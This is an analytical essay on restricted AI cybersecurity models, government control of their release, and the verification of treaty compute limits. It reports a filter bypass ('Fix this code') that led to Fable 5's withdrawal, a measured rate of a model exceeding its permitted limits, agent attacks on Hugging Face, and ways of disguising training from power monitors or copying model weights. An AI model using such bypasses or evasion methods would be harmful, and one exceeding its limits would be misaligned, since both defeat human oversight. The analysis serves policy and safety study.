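Google's stated reasons for delay fit a two-week stage fairly well. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was adjusting its filters with early testers' feedback, and that internal and external teams had attacked its protections against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google gave no date for public release when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is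 built for longer work tasks*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents the company's approach to the model's safety, is dated 13 October. As with Fable 5, the evidence concerned the protections around the model, and the company decided how much evidence was enough.

Part of OpenAI's evidence for widening access to its specialised models concerns their usefulness. TechRadar reports that OpenAI developed GPT-5.6-Cyber after researchers complained of persistent refusals, and the model's 95% completion rate addresses that complaint. But the higher the completion rate, the more the model would also help a criminal who gained access.

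OpenAI also published a safety measurement for GPT-6 Cyber. Without special safety instructions, the model went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a large improvement, but on the same day the company opened the older model to all Daybreak Red customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The evidence supported the new model much better than the one whose access widened most. (Deployed versions do get safety instructions, which may lower the 5.51% considerably.)

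### Found and patched

Glasswing's partners had used restricted models to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Anthropic says some of the organisations with early access later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure does not show how many they fixed.

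Open-source software offers a better view, because Anthropic publishes a running count. Its models flag possible flaws, and Anthropic reports some of them to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Outside security firms check part of these first, but most of the reports have gone to maintainers without that check. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the count for 22 May to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later figures:

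| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The first figure for May comes from Anthropic's progress report and covers Mythos Preview alone, while the November figure includes other Claude models.)

Over those 164 days, Anthropic and its contractors reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws still waiting for a patch, so it looks much better than the figures in the table.

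Companies can patch their own code faster because they do not have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report. Customers of Claude Security used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that repair depends more on who is responsible for the code than on which model finds the flaw.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the early data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic has a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret. It also publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details, so that others can later confirm that the details have not been changed. This answers part of Schneier's complaint, but people can check a finding only once its details are public.

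Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed the public record that September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws rated by both the Claude models and a maintainer, the models rated 91.5% as serious, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen of the flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thinks AI is valuable for finding bugs, and his figures are a reason to discount the largest totals without dismissing them.

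OpenAI's results are harder to check. It says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to write exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a report that the software's owners had patched everything. That report is probably wrong, because according to other accounts Mozilla had only begun to issue fixes and OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

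The Linux work reportedly cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per vulnerability. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had a comparable model.

### How long the head start lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so restricting Mythos limits access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model has similar ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities may differ.

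Counted from 7 April, those estimates suggest that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between July and December 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protections.

A single flaw can go through the whole process in that time. If a maintainer takes two weeks to write the patch, and users then get the customary 45 days to install it before anyone publishes the details, the total is 59 days. The trouble is the queue. On 2 November maintainers had not yet patched 4,458 of the reported flaws. At the average pace since May, that would take

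4,458 ÷ (532 ÷ 164) ≈ 1,374 days,

or almost four years. If maintainers worked three times as fast, it would still take about 15 months. Anthropic also had thousands of further candidates that nobody outside had reviewed.

This overstates the problem somewhat. Some of the reports are false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. They also probably deal with the most dangerous ones early. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a skilled attacker can study it to find the original flaw. For open-source software, the head start seems to have been too short for the repairs it was meant to allow, though it was surely better than giving attackers Mythos Preview on the first day.

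Keeping the models restricted for longer would help only if repairs sped up as well. Paying for maintainers' time may do more for security than another month of restriction. Anthropic said in May and June that checking and patching had become the bottleneck, and promised to shift its support towards them. It has since set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI has begun a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

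### Defenders left out

The first Glasswing members were mostly American, and foreign banks, regulators and governments soon asked for access, or at least a briefing on what the model had found. Anthropic responded with the June expansion. ENISA, which had only just joined, lost access after the US government's order that month, while some early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept theirs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

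Axios pointed to the wider problem that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Several of Glasswing's first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products to everyone else, so early access gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. The October terms are fairer in this respect because they admit applicants who meet published conditions, whereas in April Anthropic chose the members itself. A small firm can now see what it has to prove, although high demand has delayed Red Team reviews beyond the two-week target.

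Filters can also block defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the restrictions prevented responders from using frontier models. A solution architect at the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. But it helps only people who have already applied, so a company that has never thought about verification may discover the problem only once it is attacked.

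The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say Blue's limits still leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the protections removed. OpenAI can answer that approved researchers may apply for Red, and that thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because loosening Blue would also help any criminal who passed its checks. How much to loosen it depends on how good open-weight models have become, since there is little point in refusing a verified defender something an attacker can download.

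Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run large projects of this kind. Eight months later, the three developers still chose most of their users themselves. The main exception in Anthropic's programme was Specialized Access, where the US government took part in the review.

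## Government decisions on who gets new models: the United States, June–December 2026

The US government had helped Anthropic review applicants, and in June 2026 it went much further. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model to about 20 customers at the administration's request. No federal law required a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, and President Trump had just signed an order that expressly avoided creating such a requirement.

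### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had planned a signing ceremony for the executive order on 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in the original draft.

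Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

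Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described this as a review before public release. The public has to wait until after the partners' early access, and the order does not limit how long that can last.

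The order also addressed the backlog of repairs described in the previous section. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, with industry volunteers, to check reported flaws and coordinate patches. Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section of the order, so officials could still use their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department did so ten days later, seven weeks before the NSA's threshold was due.

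### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The dates and times below come from Axios and from Anthropic's own statements:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
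| 11 June, evening | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that its researchers have got around the filters |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
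| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers worldwide |

The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States on visas and many of Anthropic's employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not restrict.

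Restricting access by nationality was a strange way to deal with a weakness in the filters, since an American criminal could exploit it too. The directive also treated allies and adversaries alike, unlike the country tiers for fast computers and AI chips. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's filters before the release, but its British staff now needed a licence. The June order does not mention allied governments either, so it does not assure the institute of early access to American models.

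On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer filters, came back first. This order makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

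When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a licensing term, although the June order had not created a licence.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's findings were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

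Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). In one case, the researchers had also got the model to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

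The government explained much less publicly. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. If that worry was decisive, Anthropic's comparison with other models answers only part of the government's case. The letter did not explain the worry, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was decisive.

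Most security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the same questions an ordinary defender would. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that she found the filters easy to get around but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models don't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

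Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and neither expert is known to have seen the government's intelligence. Still, their main claim is easy to check by giving the same code to other models. The claim is also a foreign-availability argument, like the one exporters made about encryption. If GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to keep that ability from attackers.

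A better argument for the government is that a small bypass may be an early sign of a bigger one. Anthropic conceded on 12 June that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But this was just as likely on 9 June, when officials allowed the release. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

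The immediate result was a stricter filter, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new protections and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had withdrawn a model whose protections its own testers rated highly.

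Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two and high on how easily others can find it, especially after *Fortune* put "Fix this code" in a headline. The draft does not include a rule for combining the scores, so two governments could rank the same jailbreak differently.

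### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the Commerce Department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department notify a particular company, through what officials call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

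Using one against an AI service raised several legal problems. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the directive applied to all foreigners. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the software or its underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought the department did not already have that power.

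Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, which is that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as the makers of Alpaca did on a small scale. Ordinary software carries a similar risk, because an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. Yet under American export rules, giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. It is hard to see why a model's answers should count, since they reveal less of the model than a program reveals of its code.

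According to Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June about what the decision meant for the rest of the industry. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any known ruling on the main question. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

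The department's legal position looks weak, especially on remote access. That mattered little because Anthropic obeyed within five hours, long before a court could have ruled. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid opposing the White House.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but offered it only to about 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI had shown the model to the government beforehand and restricted the release at the government's request. It described the restriction as a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

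Accounts differ on who chose the customers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had approved them, but OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials would have a veto if their approval was required, but might only have a chance to object if OpenAI just shared a list with them.

It is also unclear why this model needed restricting. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI maintained that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. Officials may have thought Sol had reached the level of Mythos, or they may have lowered the bar.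 Because there was no published threshold, other developers could not tell which had happened or predict how the government would treat their next model.

Membership of the trusted partner group was valuable for the same reasons as early access to Mythos Preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The June order lets developers and the government choose partners together but sets no conditions for joining or procedure for applying. A regional bank that wanted to join could not look up what it had to prove, although it later could for Anthropic's own programme.

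### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. It pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

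The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worried the NSA most. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Export officials made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when they published the speed at which a computer needed an export licence but not what they knew about foreign weapons laboratories.

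### The accord and its deadlines

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the administration turned to how developers control their own models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and a board committee would oversee both.

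The accord is voluntary, but its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of its four promises concerns who may use a model, so the accord adds to the June framework without replacing it. The accord also covers the research stage, which the framework covers only when a developer asks for a review.

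On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027.

Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

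| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

An auditor hired by the first deadline may therefore have no minimum standards to audit against for a month. This is a small problem if the auditor helps to write the standards, but that would make the auditor less independent when judging them. The agreed steps also do not include publishing the audits, which is a bigger gap. The task force could learn a good deal from the audits before it reports, but the public might learn only that they took place.

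### Compared with an ordinary licence

American reactor licensing, for all its faults, gives an applicant several protections that the new arrangements mostly lack:

| | Reactor licence | June directive | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | In published law and regulations | None published | Classified tests, with the rest still unpublished in September |
| Reasons | Written decisions | No details of the security concern in the letter | Assessments shared with developers "as appropriate" |
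| Appeal | Within the agency, then in court | A lawsuit, on uncertain grounds | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
| Expiry | A fixed term, originally 40 years | No known end date, but lifted after 18 days | Up to 30 days for the government's review, and no limit on the partners' stage |

Companies have even less room to appeal than the table's appeal row suggests. The 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but not just that a decision was unreasonable, as the North Carolina towns did about their reactors.

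The administration's strongest argument is speed. It acted within a day of Amazon's call, before it could be sure how far the bypass went. If the bypass had been universal, a month of hearings would have let attackers collect exploits that nobody could take back. Discretion also let the government reverse itself in 18 days, faster than most agencies can amend a regulation. The cyber threshold may need to change every few releases, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission went 16 years without finding that any reactor had practical value.

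Officials can also point out that Anthropic had warned of the danger. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as close to a cyber weapon. The government would have looked negligent if it had ignored that warning and a later report from Amazon, and an attack had followed.

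Critics reply that the same discretion can hide favouritism or revenge. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June directive, and OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, soon faced a restriction too. Still, without written reasons, it is hard to show that the facts justified a shutdown for Anthropic but a limited preview for OpenAI.

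Urgency can justify delaying an explanation, but the government should still give one. An emergency order could lapse after, say, 14 days unless the department published its reasons, with secret details removed, and a judge could review them soon afterwards. Temporary conditions on satellite licences work similarly, ending on a fixed date unless officials renew them. Such a rule would have allowed everything the government did on 12 June, but required it to give reasons four days before it lifted the controls. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the shutdown. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to use a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

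## Checking that AI work stays within a research-only limit

A licence with published criteria and a fair appeal would still need inspectors who could tell whether a developer was obeying it. The fullest public plan for such inspections is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government wants such a treaty yet.

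The draft mostly lets people use existing AI and restricts research on improving it, nearly the opposite of a research-only exemption. But inspectors would have much the same job under either rule, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips.

### The draft treaty

The draft sets its main limits by the computation used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
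| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved techniques only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The draft's upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit would allow. A technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, the last of which would be a research-only exemption in the ordinary sense.

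Restricted research would include better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared building. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether it matched the declaration. If they could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

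The technical body's director could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This emergency power is useful mainly for tightening the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI, but they leave the details open, including how much evidence would be required.

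In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping the training of a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also cap the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. MIRI's thresholds include no cap on running speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists on-site inspectors in all of them except Aguirre's. His relies more on approval before training and on cryptographic proof, which confirms mathematically that a declared run took place. A training cap as high as his would disrupt the industry less, but it would leave less margin if smaller runs turned out to be dangerous.

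### Finding the chips

Inspectors could begin at the chip factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which every firm documents the transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would also audit stocks at the factories and interview employees. This register would resemble the IAEA's accounts of reactor fuel, since a chip, like a fuel element, has a serial number and can be in only one place.

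Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than 1,000 km from the server. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to show which country its chips were in, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

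*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) groups the available checks by whether they verify a chip's location, user or use, and considers methods that could be in place in about a year. Protection against a government that tampers with its own chips will take longer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop the best versions of this protection, plus more time to build new chips or refit existing ones. Until then, they want inspectors on site.

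Small sites are the main gap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. This is a serious problem for a rule about research, because much research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would leave twice the capacity of eight H100s unmonitored.

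### A copied model leaves nothing missing

Even a perfect register of chips would not show who had a copy of a model. Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025. At one byte per parameter the file is about 1 terabyte. Over a 1-gigabit connection, which many offices have, copying it takes

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds,

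or 2 hours and 20 minutes. The original stays where it was.

The IAEA accounts for reactor fuel by checking whether any material is missing. The same method would not reveal the theft of AI files by copying, because the originals would still be there.

Inspectors would instead have to monitor what leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the operator's declarations. The proposal does not cover how to decide whether the declared work is allowed. Operators could also limit the cluster's outgoing bandwidth. At 1 megabit per second, copying the same file would take 97 days. A connection that slow is enough for a model that answers questions in text, but not for a research team that moves models between sites.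 It also would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

### Counting computation

Inspectors who know which chips a developer has can work out the most computation it could have done. At low numerical precision and half of its top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s performs

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

A single hidden cluster at the size limit would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. MIRI chose the size limit because few people would spend two years secretly training a model that would be out of date when finished. Ten such clusters could reach the cap together in 72 days if their owners could train one model across all of them without losing much speed, so the draft restricts research on this kind of training.

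Inspectors can check declared work by repeating part of the training and comparing the result with what the developer reported. No developer is publicly known to have had an entire frontier run checked this way. A repeat only confirms that the declared run took place, so inspectors still need to know about every chip to rule out undeclared runs.

The other weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest permitted run after three years would be worth

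3³ = 27 times

as much as at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the original methods. If efficiency improved six times a year, it would be worth

6³ = 216 times

as much. That is equivalent to 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the threshold in California's law. Access would have widened a great deal without any change in the rule. The fixed speed limits on exported computers in the 1990s had the opposite problem, because they came to cover ordinary machines.

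The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, or 6 to about 150 times over three years. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly above this range, so the 216-fold gain over three years is best read as a fast case.

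The estimate may be too high or too low. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve faster or slower than that. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design used by nearly all language models today, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. But Scher cites later work which found that the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. If those innovations help most in very large runs, a developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from them.

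The treaty's research ban is meant to slow these gains. Scher expects effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If the ban reduced the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the permitted run would be only 3.4 times as effective after three years.

Governments could also keep lowering the cap. To offset three years of threefold annual gains, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. But a cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 27 days, so governments would also have to monitor smaller clusters, which are the hardest for inspectors to find.

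### Telling training from ordinary use

A rule might let a company run an existing model for customers but not train a new one. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring the chips' power use. During training, a chip processes some examples, works out how to change the model's parameters, and then updates them. The update depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation, so the chip's power use dips briefly in a recognisable way. Running the model to answer questions, which engineers call inference, doesn't involve this update.

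Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The operator could falsify readings from the chip's own software, but not from a sensor that the inspector owned and protected. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training. All of the disguises made training much slower, and most failed against an improved detector, although one was considerably harder to catch.

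Their detector has to learn what training looks like, whereas the system tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

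This method depends on a clean reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the system raises alarms almost constantly whenever the operator does that work, so the inspectors soon notice the omission. Secretly training a model during the recording causes a much worse problem, because the system may then accept training as normal and miss hidden training later, without any false alarms to suggest a fault. Inspectors can test the system by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

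Kimpson used one chip and a small model. At the same false-alarm rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond to fewer false alarms by acting only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run occupies thousands of them at once. But someone would have to test that on a real cluster.

A single meter for the whole building would be simpler. In a large training run, the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that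 used the best disguise tested. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

Telling training from inference helps enforce a ban on training, but it is much less useful for a research-only limit, which would normally allow some training. Research can also consist largely of inference, for example when AI agents write code and plan experiments. Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, because the model generates many attempts at a task between updates. Scher expects that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

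### Testing what the model can do

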